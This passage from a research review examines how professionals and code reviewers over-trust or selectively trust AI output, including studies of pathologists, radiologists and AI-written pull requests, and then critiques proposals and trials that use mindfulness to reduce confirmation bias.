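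Debate also did badly against the standard that Recchia and colleagues recommend. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, chose the right claim 85% of the time before it read any debate, far more often than people did after reading one. Accepting a model's own answer would have worked better here, as long as the model was honest. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume honesty, but reviewers in those cases may still know or guess which side the model would favour. Researchers could tell some participants which side that is before the debate, to see whether they still learn from the arguments or go back to deferring to the model.

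## Professionals reviewing AI output

Most participants in the question-answering experiments knew little about the subjects they were checking. Professionals can usually judge a case without help, so they should catch more wrong answers. But they may also favour AI advice that matches their own opinion, even when both are wrong.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this pattern in the tumour-cell estimates of the 28 pathology experts mentioned earlier. These estimates matter because some genetic tests can miss a mutation if the share of tumour cells in the sample is too low. Twenty-five of the experts were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert assessed 20 images alone, then again with predictions from a real image-recognition model. The model was very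 accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on many of the others.

The researchers were interested in "false confirmation", in which the AI repeats an expert's mistake. Suppose 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, but the expert first estimates 25% and the AI estimates 30%. The expert may take the AI's estimate as support and settle on 28%.

To look for confirmation bias, the researchers selected 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than 5 points off and the expert's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. The closer the AI's figure was to the first estimate, the closer the final estimate was to the AI's figure, with a slope of 0.61 (p < .001). If the AI and the expert were initially 10 points apart, the final estimate was typically about 6 points from the AI's. But an expert who always moved 39% of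 the way towards the AI would produce the same slope without favouring advice that matched their own view. The researchers recognised this, so they also compared how much weight experts gave the AI's figure when it was close to their first estimate and when it was far away.

| Result for wrong final estimates | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
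| Weight of the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They do not test whether the weights of 0.60 and 0.43 differ reliably. Judging from the standard errors (0.17 and 0.06), a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .35).

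The choice of cases may also have created part of the gap. Suppose the right figure is 40%, the expert first says 20% and the AI says 40%. The analysis excludes an expert who adopts the AI's figure, because the final estimate is right, but keeps one who ignores it and stays wrong. The "further away" group therefore lost some of the people who had followed the AI most closely. This could not happen in the other group, where the researchers kept only cases in which the AI was also wrong. Analysing all the cases, including those with a correct final estimate, would avoid this problem.

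The difference in confidence is also hard to interpret. People should become more confident when an independent second opinion agrees with theirs. The experts could not tell that the AI had made the same mistake, so even someone reasoning well could have approved these wrong estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenbacke in which physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis about ear infections after an AI had confirmed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors. This shows that shared mistakes are dangerous, whether or not the physicians were biased.

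An AI's agreement with a professional is weaker evidence if the AI has already seen the professional's answer, because its opinion is then not independent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, some clinicians gave an AI their three initial diagnoses before it offered its own, while others received its opinion first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

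AI output can also raise confidence without prompting people to look at the case again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments of mammograms. When they changed only their confidence, they most often said they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment. When they changed the rating itself, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

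### A ten-second timer

The pathology experts assessed half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. Each of these images blurred three-quarters of the way through the countdown, but experts could still enter an estimate after it ended. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the timer weakened confirmation bias, because the slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. They had expected the timer to strengthen the bias.

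This difference could be due to chance (p is roughly .16), or it may just reflect greater reliance on the AI. A slope of 0.65 means that experts moved about 35% of the way towards the AI's figure, and a slope of 0.56 means they moved about 44%. Across all the estimates, a measure similar to the weight of advice rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it (p = .005).

Relying on the AI more was not necessarily a mistake. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts' average error was 13.6 points without AI and 11.7 with it. With the timer, their average error was 15.3 points without AI and 12.2 with it.

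The AI was less helpful at the 25% threshold, which matters for one type of DNA test. In 67 cases, experts followed the AI to the other side of the threshold, which corrected 29 wrong judgments but overturned 38 right ones. Half of those 38 mistakes occurred with the timer, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. The mistakes were larger with the timer, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it, but there were too few cases to rule out chance.

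### Psychologists and triage recommendations

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students descriptions of patients, along with a mock AI's assessments and triage recommendations (how urgently patients needed care and what kind). Participants were more willing to trust and accept recommendations that matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment.

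Bashkirova and Krpan interpret this as confirmation bias, but an unbiased reviewer would show the same preference. Suppose a psychologist is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and there are two possible diagnoses. When they agree, they are right 92% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right only 43% of the time, so the psychologist should reject its recommendation. If the psychologist is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in only 25% of disagreements, so better experts should be more sceptical of contrary advice. To demonstrate bias, researchers would need to show that people reject contrary advice more often than their own accuracy justifies.

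*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes closer to this test because it reports how often clinicians were right after accepting or rejecting an AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right 96% of the time. They rejected it in the other 104, usually keeping their first diagnosis, and were right only 32% of the time.

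Professors of otology, the study of the ear, rejected 34% of the contrary recommendations, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. But the professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases in which they rejected the AI's diagnosis. Being too attached to their first diagnoses could explain this. However, the AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 15 cases, and the professors may not have known how accurate it was.

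### Experience and wrong advice in radiology

Experience protects reviewers more when the AI is wrong, although findings differ on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that did not exist.

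*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggested ratings supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right / wrong | Falsely marked places rated "certainly" clear without / with AI |
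|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% / 20% | 63% / 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% / 25% | 60% / 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% / 46% | 63% / 63% |

In the brain-scan study, the false marks did not change how often very experienced readers were certain that a place was clear. In the mammogram study, even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a mark on a blood vessel gives the reader something to check, while a rating of suspicion involves more judgment. But each experience group in the brain-scan study had only three readers, so the result may not hold for other very experienced readers. The mammogram figures may also overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with unaided reading.

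Both experiments are better evidence of automation bias than of confirmation bias. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, so the readers had no fresh opinion to defend. Deferring to the AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI.

Other medical studies also suggest that expertise partly protects against incorrect AI advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But an earlier version of the review concluded that clinicians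 often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Experts may therefore resist bad advice partly because they resist advice in general, which is a disadvantage when the AI is usually right.

### Code review when output doubles

Participants in these experiments had to look at every case, but at work people may approve something after a glance or without looking at all. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the records of a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) between January 2024 and April 2026.

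Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

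The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have barely opened it.

Reviewers at the company did not seem to trust AI-written code more than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The decline in reviewing therefore looks more like a result of workload than of special deference to AI, though the labeled pull requests may also differ in other ways.

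Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations working on AI and found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it. When people do review AI code, they may work harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code.

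Many reviewers now use AI themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved most attention. This may help an overloaded reviewer find the risky parts of a change, but a reviewer who follows the AI's guidance is less likely to find a fault that the AI overlooked.

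### Why few reverts do not prove good review

As output doubled at the company, the share of pull requests that were reverted (undone by a later change, often because they had caused a problem) declined slightly. If weaker reviews had let many more serious faults through, one might expect that share to rise. The decline is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues say, but it doesn't establish that reviewers caught as many faults as before.

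The share of changes that people later revert because of a fault depends on three things:

share reverted = share faulty × share of faults that review misses × share of missed faults that someone notices and reverts

Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, reviewers miss 40% of the faults, and developers later revert half of the faulty changes that got through. Developers then revert 2% of all changes. They still revert 2% if AI halves the share of faulty changes to 5% but reviewers miss 80% of the faults. They also revert 2% if the share of faulty changes stays at 10%, reviewers miss 80% of the faults, and developers revert only a quarter of the faulty changes that got through. The last case is plausible when fewer people read the code, because faults are then less likely to be noticed and reverted.

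Developers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the one that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold with AI use by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points (p = .78), so the developers may just have been busier.

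The study also counted reverts without tracing which changes they undid, so it cannot show whether changes approved without comment were reverted more often. Faults that make code harder to maintain, or that attackers might exploit years later, may never lead to a revert. And if AI reviewers caught faults that people missed, the company's overall review could have remained good while its human reviewers became less careful.

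Experienced developers could give a more direct measure by examining a random sample of approved changes without being told who wrote each change or how it had been reviewed. Their findings could provide an estimate of how many faults each kind of review had missed.

### Time pressure in experiments and at work

Experiments and workplace records have nearly opposite strengths. Rosbach and colleagues knew the right answer for each image and recorded the experts' first estimates, so they could see when the AI led an expert to change a right judgment to a wrong one. But the experts' decisions didn't affect patients, and they saw more AI errors than a useful medical tool would normally make. The study by He and colleagues followed people at work over 28 months, but it had no record of what reviewers believed before they approved a change, or of which changes were faulty. Confirmation bias could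 therefore be common at the company without showing up in these data.

The company's code review records do show time pressure more realistically. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally face a pile of cases, not a countdown for each image. Code reviewers also face a growing pile, and they responded by commenting on a smaller share of it. Similarly, analysts in the crisis simulation forwarded faulty data when they were short of time. But the analysts knew about the fault, while a reviewer who approves code without a comment may not know that anything is wrong.

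Time pressure may also affect which opinion people rely on. In research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when they had little time, but time pressure did not significantly increase confirmation bias among software testers. The pathology experts moved further towards the AI's answer under time pressure. People in a hurry may find it easiest to rely on a ready-made answer, so time pressure could strengthen automation bias in those who see an AI's answer and confirmation bias in those who have only their own.

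Experimenters could test this by giving professionals realistic backlogs, some long and some short, that contain known faults, and asking for a first judgment on some items before showing the AI's verdict. If a longer backlog made people miss more faults even when they hadn't seen the AI's verdict, lack of time would be a better explanation than deference. If it made them defend their own first judgments more often, time pressure would be strengthening confirmation bias.

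## What mindful debiasing is supposed to do

A remedy for reviewers' confirmation bias would have to work for people with a queue of cases and little time for each. Paulus and colleagues had similar conditions in mind when they proposed mindful debiasing for crisis teams. They reason that crises cause stress, stress makes people more prone to bias, and mindfulness relieves some of that stress. A mindful analyst would also be more open to new or different information and more aware of their own thinking. They hope mindfulness would help with both faulty data and confirmation bias.

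The paper presents mindful debiasing as a subject for future research. It doesn't describe what a team would do to become mindful, how much practice that would take, or how to measure whether it had worked. It also recommends bias-awareness training, nudges built into software and reviews after a crisis, but doesn't explain whether these are ways of becoming mindful or alternatives to it. Anyone who wants to test the proposal must first work out what it means, and the best guide is the earlier work the paper cites.

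### Where the idea comes from

The definition of mindfulness comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who holds that mindless people settle on one meaning of a piece of information and stop considering others. The review *The concept of mindfulness in information systems research* lists five features of mindfulness: openness to novelty, alertness to distinctions, sensitivity to context, awareness of several perspectives, and a focus on the present. In the simulation, a mindful analyst who found the column of bed numbers empty might have asked whether a colleague's copy was empty too.

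Butler and Gray applied the idea in 2006 to people and organisations that depend on complex, imperfect technology. Paulus and colleagues cite them for the point that less mindful people rely on old categories and miss what is new. Lichtner, Karanasios and Iannacci (2023) write in *Walking the line* that Butler and Gray also argued that an unreliable system can make people more mindful by driving them to consult other sources. For AI review, this implies that users have less reason to question a model as it becomes more accurate.

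The idea of organisational mindfulness comes from studies of workplaces such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where one error can be disastrous. Mindful organisations reward people who report failures and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. These arrangements help people act on problems as well as notice them. Paulus and colleagues describe mindfulness mainly as a state of an individual's mind, although nobody in their simulation was responsible for merging the files.

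Thatcher and colleagues developed a narrower notion, "IT mindfulness". *Using IT Mindfulness to Mitigate the Negative Consequences of Technostress* (Ioannou and Papazafeiropoulou, 2017) quotes their definition, which describes a trait of people who pay attention to detail when working with technology, consider other uses for it and take an interest in its features and failures. An interest in failures could help a reviewer learn what kinds of mistake a model tends to make. But someone can enjoy exploring a program without doubting any particular answer it gives.

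On metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking, Paulus and colleagues cite *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013), a review of ways to reduce bias in doctors. The review groups metacognition with reflection and mindfulness as ways of stepping back from an intuitive judgment and checking it by analysis. In the studies it lists there, deliberately reflecting on their first diagnoses led doctors to better diagnoses in difficult cases. These findings support a deliberate second look at a case, but not necessarily a general habit of mindfulness.

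### What awareness of one's errors could achieve

Paulus and colleagues also cite *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* (Rollwage and Fleming, 2021) for the idea that better metacognition might reduce the effects of confirmation bias. That study used computer simulations and had no human participants. In each round, a simulated decision-maker chose between two options after one piece of unreliable evidence, received a second piece, and made a final choice.

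An unbiased decision-maker gave the second piece of evidence full weight. A biased one gave it more weight if it supported the first choice and less if it opposed it. In a third version, the bias depended on confidence, so that contrary evidence had the weight

w = 1 − b × (2 × confidence − 1)

Here b is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1, and confidence is the decision-maker's estimated probability of being right, which starts at 0.5 for a pure guess. With b = 1, a decision-maker who is 75% sure gives contrary evidence half its proper weight, like the biased reviewer in the earlier example with 200 answers. One who is 60% sure gives it 80% of its proper weight, and one who is 95% sure gives it only 10%. Confidence in a wrong answer is therefore especially harmful, because it reduces the weight given to evidence that could correct the answer.

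A strong bias that ignored confidence reduced accuracy from 85% to about 77%. When the bias depended on confidence, accuracy was only slightly lower than without bias. When confidence was an unusually good guide to whether the first choice was right, the biased decision-makers were about 2–3 percentage points more accurate than the unbiased ones. This happened only if confidence drew on information that the first choice had not used. For example, a reviewer might approve a table and then realise that they had skipped the footnotes.

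In this model, metacognition limits the harm from confirmation bias without removing the bias, since confident decision-makers still discount contrary evidence. A trial that only counted requests for supporting and opposing datasets, like the survey in The Hague, could therefore miss some of the benefit. The model also doesn't cover the search for evidence, because every decision-maker automatically receives a second piece. Human reviewers who feel sure of an answer may never look for more evidence.

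### Two meanings of mindfulness

*Socio-cognitive mindfulness in nursing*, a review, distinguishes two schools of mindfulness. Langer's socio-cognitive mindfulness means actively noticing new things and staying open to new categories and perspectives, without meditation. Meditative mindfulness, which Jon Kabat-Zinn developed from Buddhist traditions, means paying attention to present experience without judging it. People usually train it by meditating. It entered mental health treatment in the 1980s as a way to reduce stress.

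Suppose a reviewer is checking an AI summary of a patient's records after a long morning. Meditative mindfulness might help the reviewer notice their impatience, let it pass and return to the text. Langer's socio-cognitive mindfulness might prompt them to ask how this patient differs from the last one and what the summary could have left out. Meditation could therefore help a reviewer who is too tense to concentrate, while Langer's approach could help one who is calm but has stopped considering alternatives.

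The two schools also treat judgment differently. In the meditative tradition, people observe thoughts and events without judging them as good or bad, or true or false. A reviewer has to decide whether an answer is true, but observing first might still help by delaying a hasty verdict. A study of Langer's method could not test that idea, because the method does not train people to suspend judgment.

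Researchers measure the two kinds of mindfulness with different questionnaires. *Langerian mindfulness, quality of life and psychological symptoms* describes the Langer Mindfulness Scale, which originally covered novelty seeking, novelty producing, engagement and flexibility. Someone could score high on all four and still find it hard to observe a worry without reacting to it. If meditation lowers stress in a trial, we can't infer that noticing new things would too, and if an exercise in noticing new things makes people less biased, that isn't evidence that meditation would.

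The sources behind mindful debiasing sometimes mix meditation with Langer's concept of mindfulness. Ioannou and Papazafeiropoulou introduce their study partly with the benefits of mindfulness meditation, but their questionnaire measured IT mindfulness, which is based on Langer's work. Rollwage and Fleming cite two studies of training that improved metacognition, one of which used meditation. Paulus and colleagues define mindfulness in Langer's terms, so they would need evidence that Langer's approach also improves metacognition.

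### Five claims that researchers could test separately

The proposal claims fairly explicitly that mindfulness would reduce stress, help people notice more, make them more open to contrary information and make them more aware of their own errors. It also depends on people doing more about the problems they notice. Otherwise, mindful analysts could notice faulty data and still pass it on.

The earlier health ministry example, in which a model skipped two of 40 clinics, shows what each claim would mean for a reviewer.

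| Claim | What the reviewer would do or feel | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less stress | Feel calmer despite a long queue of tables | Stress ratings during the work |
| More noticing | Notice that only 38 clinics appear | Share of planted faults mentioned |
| More openness to contrary information | Take a nurse's report of full wards seriously | Weight given to equally strong supporting and opposing evidence |
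| Better awareness of one's own errors | Feel less sure of wrongly approved tables than of correctly approved ones | Difference in confidence between right and wrong decisions |
| More follow-through | Find the missing reports or send the table back | Share of noticed faults resolved before approval |

Each of these steps could improve without the others. A calmer reviewer might worry less about mistakes and check fewer entries. A reviewer who notices more oddities might also send back more tables that are correct. A reviewer might notice the nurse's call and still dismiss it as an exception. We could not tell from a single "mindfulness" score which steps had changed.

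The evidence that Paulus and colleagues cite is weaker than their claim that mindfulness "has been found to alleviate" some of the stress that technology causes. Ioannou and Papazafeiropoulou surveyed 440 working people once, online, and asked them to rate their own IT mindfulness, stress from technology, satisfaction and performance. People with more IT mindfulness reported less stress (a coefficient of −0.54). But nobody received any training, and lower stress could instead make people more mindful, since people who are not overloaded have more time to explore their software. The stresses, such as constant messages and fear of losing one's job to new technology, also differ from those of an epidemic. The survey did not measure confirmation bias, so it can't show that calmer people are less biased.

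Lichtner and colleagues offer a more realistic picture of noticing at work in their study of staff at a large UK hospital who prescribed, checked and gave out medicines using a computer system. They treated "questioning the information" on the screen as a sign of mindfulness. One pharmacist, for example, questioned a correct prescription for the painkiller tramadol because the patient was about to leave hospital and tramadol, a controlled drug, would be harder to get at home. A reviewer of an AI treatment plan might similarly find every fact correct and still notice that the plan does not suit the patient's circumstances.

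In the hospital study, thorough checks sometimes required pharmacists to look up test results or speak to colleagues, and they did not always have time. The hospital therefore had two levels of review, one limited to the prescription itself and another that considered the patient as a whole. Langer argues that mindfulness takes no more mental effort than mindlessness, but even if that is true of noticing a possible problem, finding out whether the problem is real often takes extra effort.

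### Noticing a fault and acting on it

The main objection to mindful debiasing comes from the simulation that inspired it. All three groups noticed that their infection data differed, but none corrected the data. If mindfulness mainly helps people notice things, it may improve a step at which the groups had already succeeded. No group noticed that the bed numbers were missing, so the objection does not apply there.

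The share of faults that a reviewer corrects is the share they notice multiplied by the share of those that they follow up. A reviewer who notices 60% of faults and follows up half of those corrects 30%. If training raises the share they notice to 80%, they correct 40%. But if they never follow up, noticing more makes no difference. A reviewer with time to investigate only three faults a day will not correct more by noticing ten instead of six, although they may be able to pick more serious ones.

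Croskerry and colleagues give a general reason to take the objection seriously. They describe debiasing as a series of stages in which people become aware of bias, learn to detect it, consider a change, decide on it, start it and keep it up. They warn that awareness doesn't guarantee the later stages, and that even people who suspect a bias may be unable to correct their judgment. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* found a similar problem in the type of group task the simulation was based on. Participants gave extra weight to arguments just because they were repeated, in some cases even after being warned about this.

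A ward pharmacist at the hospital said that nurses would record that a medicine was unavailable and then do nothing about ordering it. A nurse manager suspected that nurses questioned prescriptions less because they expected pharmacists to have questioned them already. Someone reviewing AI output could likewise add the comment "two clinics missing?" and approve the table, assuming that someone else would look into it.

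The best reply is that mindfulness means sustained attention, and the analysts tried only intermittently to correct the data. If they had kept paying attention to the problem, somebody might have merged the files in time. When one member uploaded a copy for everyone to use, a mindful analyst might still have seen it as one of several conflicting versions instead of as "the data".

Langer's emphasis on distinctions strengthens this reply. The analyst who mentioned possible underreporting treated the fault as a familiar one, poor data in an emergency. A mindful analyst might have noticed that these cases were different, because colleagues had them on file.

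However, the analysts had not simply forgotten the problem, since at least one mentioned it when briefing the decision-makers. Even then, nobody merged the files. The reply is therefore more plausible if mindfulness would have changed how the analysts understood the problem than if it would only have reminded them of it.

Defining mindfulness too broadly also risks making the proposal impossible to disprove. Lichtner and colleagues call it mindless to record a missing medicine without ordering it. If every failure to act counts as mindlessness, mindful people always act by definition. Paulus and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that participants might have been more mindful had they discussed the data's limits more. That treats a behaviour that mindfulness is meant to produce as its cause.

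A fair test would measure mindfulness before the task and, separately, follow-through during it. It should also include a group without mindfulness training that lists unresolved faults on a whiteboard, with a name beside each one, so that the faults stay in view and someone is responsible for them. If that group corrected as many faults as the mindful one, teams could get the same benefit without mindfulness training.

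## Trials of mindfulness against cognitive bias

In most trials so far, researchers gave some people a short exercise in noticing or meditating and others a different task, then compared their answers on tests of biased thinking. No participants had to correct faulty data, so these trials can show whether mindfulness changes people's judgments but not whether it gets them to act on a problem. The most encouraging result comes from a small study with a misleading statistical test, and larger trials did not reproduce it.

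### Noticing three new things

*Cognitive biases and mindfulness* (Maymin and Langer, 2021) tested Langer's claim that people can become mindful almost at once, without training. In June 2020, an online survey randomly assigned 109 people to three groups. The 32 people in the "mindful" group first chose between two computer-generated images with subtle differences, looked for a missing fruit in a pair of pictures, and tried to see both a vase and two faces in an optical illusion. They then wrote down three things around them that they had never noticed before. A "low mindful" group of 39 did easier versions of these tasks and could list things they had already noticed. The other 38 went straight to the questions.

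Everyone then answered questions on 22 biases. In one, they read about a shy, tidy man and judged whether he was more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Many people choose librarian because the description fits, and forget that there are far more farmers. Other questions covered anchoring, overconfidence and people's reluctance to sell a lottery ticket for twice what they had paid.

Maymin and Langer found little difference in mindfulness between the low mindful group and the group with no exercise, so they merged the two. The mindful group did better than these 77 people on 19 of the 22 tasks and scored higher on 11 of the 14 questions in the Langer Mindfulness Scale.

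They concluded that noticing three new things is likely to make decisions about ten points more rational on a 100-point scale. In their published results, however, the average difference across the 22 tasks is only about 5.5 points. The differences ranged from a gain of 22 points on one task to losses of 13 and 15 points on two others.

One of those losses was on a question about risk, where the mindful group was less willing to take a favourable gamble. Maymin and Langer suggest that mindful people may sensibly have picked the safe option, which came first, and moved on to more interesting questions. But if both good and bad answers can be signs of mindfulness, no result could count against the theory.

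### Two larger trials

*Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases* (Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with German-speaking volunteers. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for both trials before collecting data. They randomised 591 people in the first trial and 335 in the second, although some dropped out or failed the quality checks. They also reanalysed the original data, comparing the mindful group with the group that had done no exercise.

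| | Original study | First new trial | Second new trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People compared (exercise / no exercise) | 32 / 38 | 211 / 268 | 158 / 141 |
| Exercise | All four parts | Noticing new things only | All four parts |
| Bias tasks | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| Average score on the tasks | 57% / 51% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 47% |
| Average on the Langer Mindfulness Scale | 4.54 / 4.49 | Not measured | 5.13 / 5.22 |

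In both new trials, people who did the exercise scored slightly lower than those who didn't, but chance could easily explain the differences. The first trial is more informative because it was larger. Its researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen amount, and found that the exercise changed scores by less than one task out of 11. Judging from the reported averages and spreads, any benefit was probably no more than about 2 percentage points. The original groups had differed by 7 points on the same 11 tasks.

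The equivalence test was inconclusive in the second trial, which had fewer people than the 564 the researchers had calculated they would need. The trials also differed from the original in ways that could have affected the results. The first told participants to answer "intuitively", which might have discouraged the careful thinking the exercise was meant to encourage. The second dropped that instruction but mistakenly put the noticing task at the beginning of the exercise instead of the end.

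In the first trial, more people also dropped out of the exercise group than the other group. If the least patient people gave up when they had to type an answer, those who remained should have been better than average at tricky questions. Such dropout would have made the exercise look more useful than it was, so it cannot explain why the trial found no benefit.

The exercise did not raise scores on the Langer Mindfulness Scale either, in the second trial or in the original data (p = .75). Perhaps it did not make people more mindful, in which case we cannot learn from these trials whether mindful people are less biased. Or perhaps the scale missed a real change. Respondents say whether they agree with statements such as "I am very creative", and few would change their answer because they had just looked around the room. In either case, longer training might still help, but there is little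 reason to expect much from a warm-up of a few minutes.

### Why 19 out of 22 was misleading

Maymin and Langer concluded that the exercise worked based on a binomial test, which treats each task like a coin toss. If the exercise did nothing, each task would be equally likely to favour either group, and the chance of at least 19 of the 22 tasks favouring the group that did the exercise would be about one in 2,300.

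Thiedmann and colleagues explain that this test treated the percentages in each group as known facts about people who do or do not do the exercise, when they were only estimates from small samples. On one puzzle about shapes, for example, 28.1% of the mindful group and 27.3% of the others gave the right answer. With one fewer right answer, the mindful group would have scored lower than the others. The test still counted this result in favor of mindfulness, just as it did the 22-point gap on another task.

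Small gaps would matter less if the 22 comparisons were independent, because lucky wins and unlucky losses would tend to cancel out. But the same people answered all the questions, so if the mindful group happened to include more people who were good at such puzzles, it would tend to win on many tasks at once. If all 22 tasks measured exactly the same ability, the group with the abler people would win every time. The mindful group would then have a one-in-two chance of winning all 22 by luck, but the binomial test would give that chance as one in four million.

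The actual tasks were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of about 0.09 implied by the reliability that Thiedmann and colleagues calculated for the original data. In a simple model with that correlation, if the exercise had no effect, one group would outperform the other on at least 19 tasks in about 1 in 80 studies. The original result would still be unusual, but almost 30 times as likely as the binomial test suggested.

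A more standard approach is to calculate each person's average score and compare the groups. In the original data, this gives the 57% and 51% in the table, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). The 95% range for the effect runs from slight harm to a large benefit. The reanalysis therefore shows only that the original study was too small to tell whether the exercise worked. The new trials provide stronger evidence against the exercise.

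According to Thiedmann and colleagues, other publications had cited the original study 41 times by February 2025, often as evidence for mindfulness in general. Citing it that way goes beyond even what the study claimed, since none of its participants meditated.

### Whether anyone measured confirmation bias

One of the 22 tasks measured confirmation bias, with a multiple-choice version of Wason's card problem. Seven of the 32 people in the mindful group (21.9%) answered correctly, compared with 12 of the other 77 (15.6%). If the mindful group had done only as well as the others, about five of its members would have answered correctly, two fewer than actually did. Chance could easily explain this difference (p is roughly .4), and a study would need about 600 people in each group to detect a difference of this size 80% of the time.

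The question had five possible answers, so someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Neither group clearly beat that.

Thiedmann and colleagues left the card problem out of both trials because it needs pictures and they had chosen tasks that did not. The dispute over the original study is therefore mostly about other biases, such as judging people by stereotypes or misjudging probabilities. It affects the evidence on confirmation bias only indirectly, by casting doubt on the idea that a brief noticing exercise improves thinking in general.

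Muchow and Kleyman (2020) presented a more direct test, *Staying in the Filter Bubble*, as a poster at an online psychology conference. They assigned people to a mindfulness exercise or a control condition, then had them select articles that supported or opposed their original attitude. This resembles the survey in The Hague. They reported more confirmation bias after the mindfulness exercise.

This result deserves little weight. The poster's three-sentence abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the increase. It also doesn't describe the exercise, which could have been meditation or something like Langer's noticing task. Conference posters usually get less scrutiny than journal articles, and in a small sample an increase like this could be due to chance.

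It is still a reason for later trials to look for harm as well as benefit. Thiedmann and colleagues had planned to test only whether the exercise improved people's answers. When their results leaned towards worse answers, they switched to a test that could detect changes in either direction.

### Meditation and unwelcome information

Paulus and colleagues took their definition of mindful debiasing from Langer, so trials of meditation are less relevant to it. But some of these trials involved weeks of practice, and one examined something close to openness to contrary information.

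In *Mindfulness Reduces Information Avoidance*, Ash, Sgroi and colleagues recruited 261 people in the UK who did not meditate. Every day for two weeks, one group followed a 15-minute guided meditation, while the other listened for the same time to relaxing music introduced by the same instructor. Participants then read 13 imaginary scenarios and rated how willing they would be to receive information that might cause them worry or regret.

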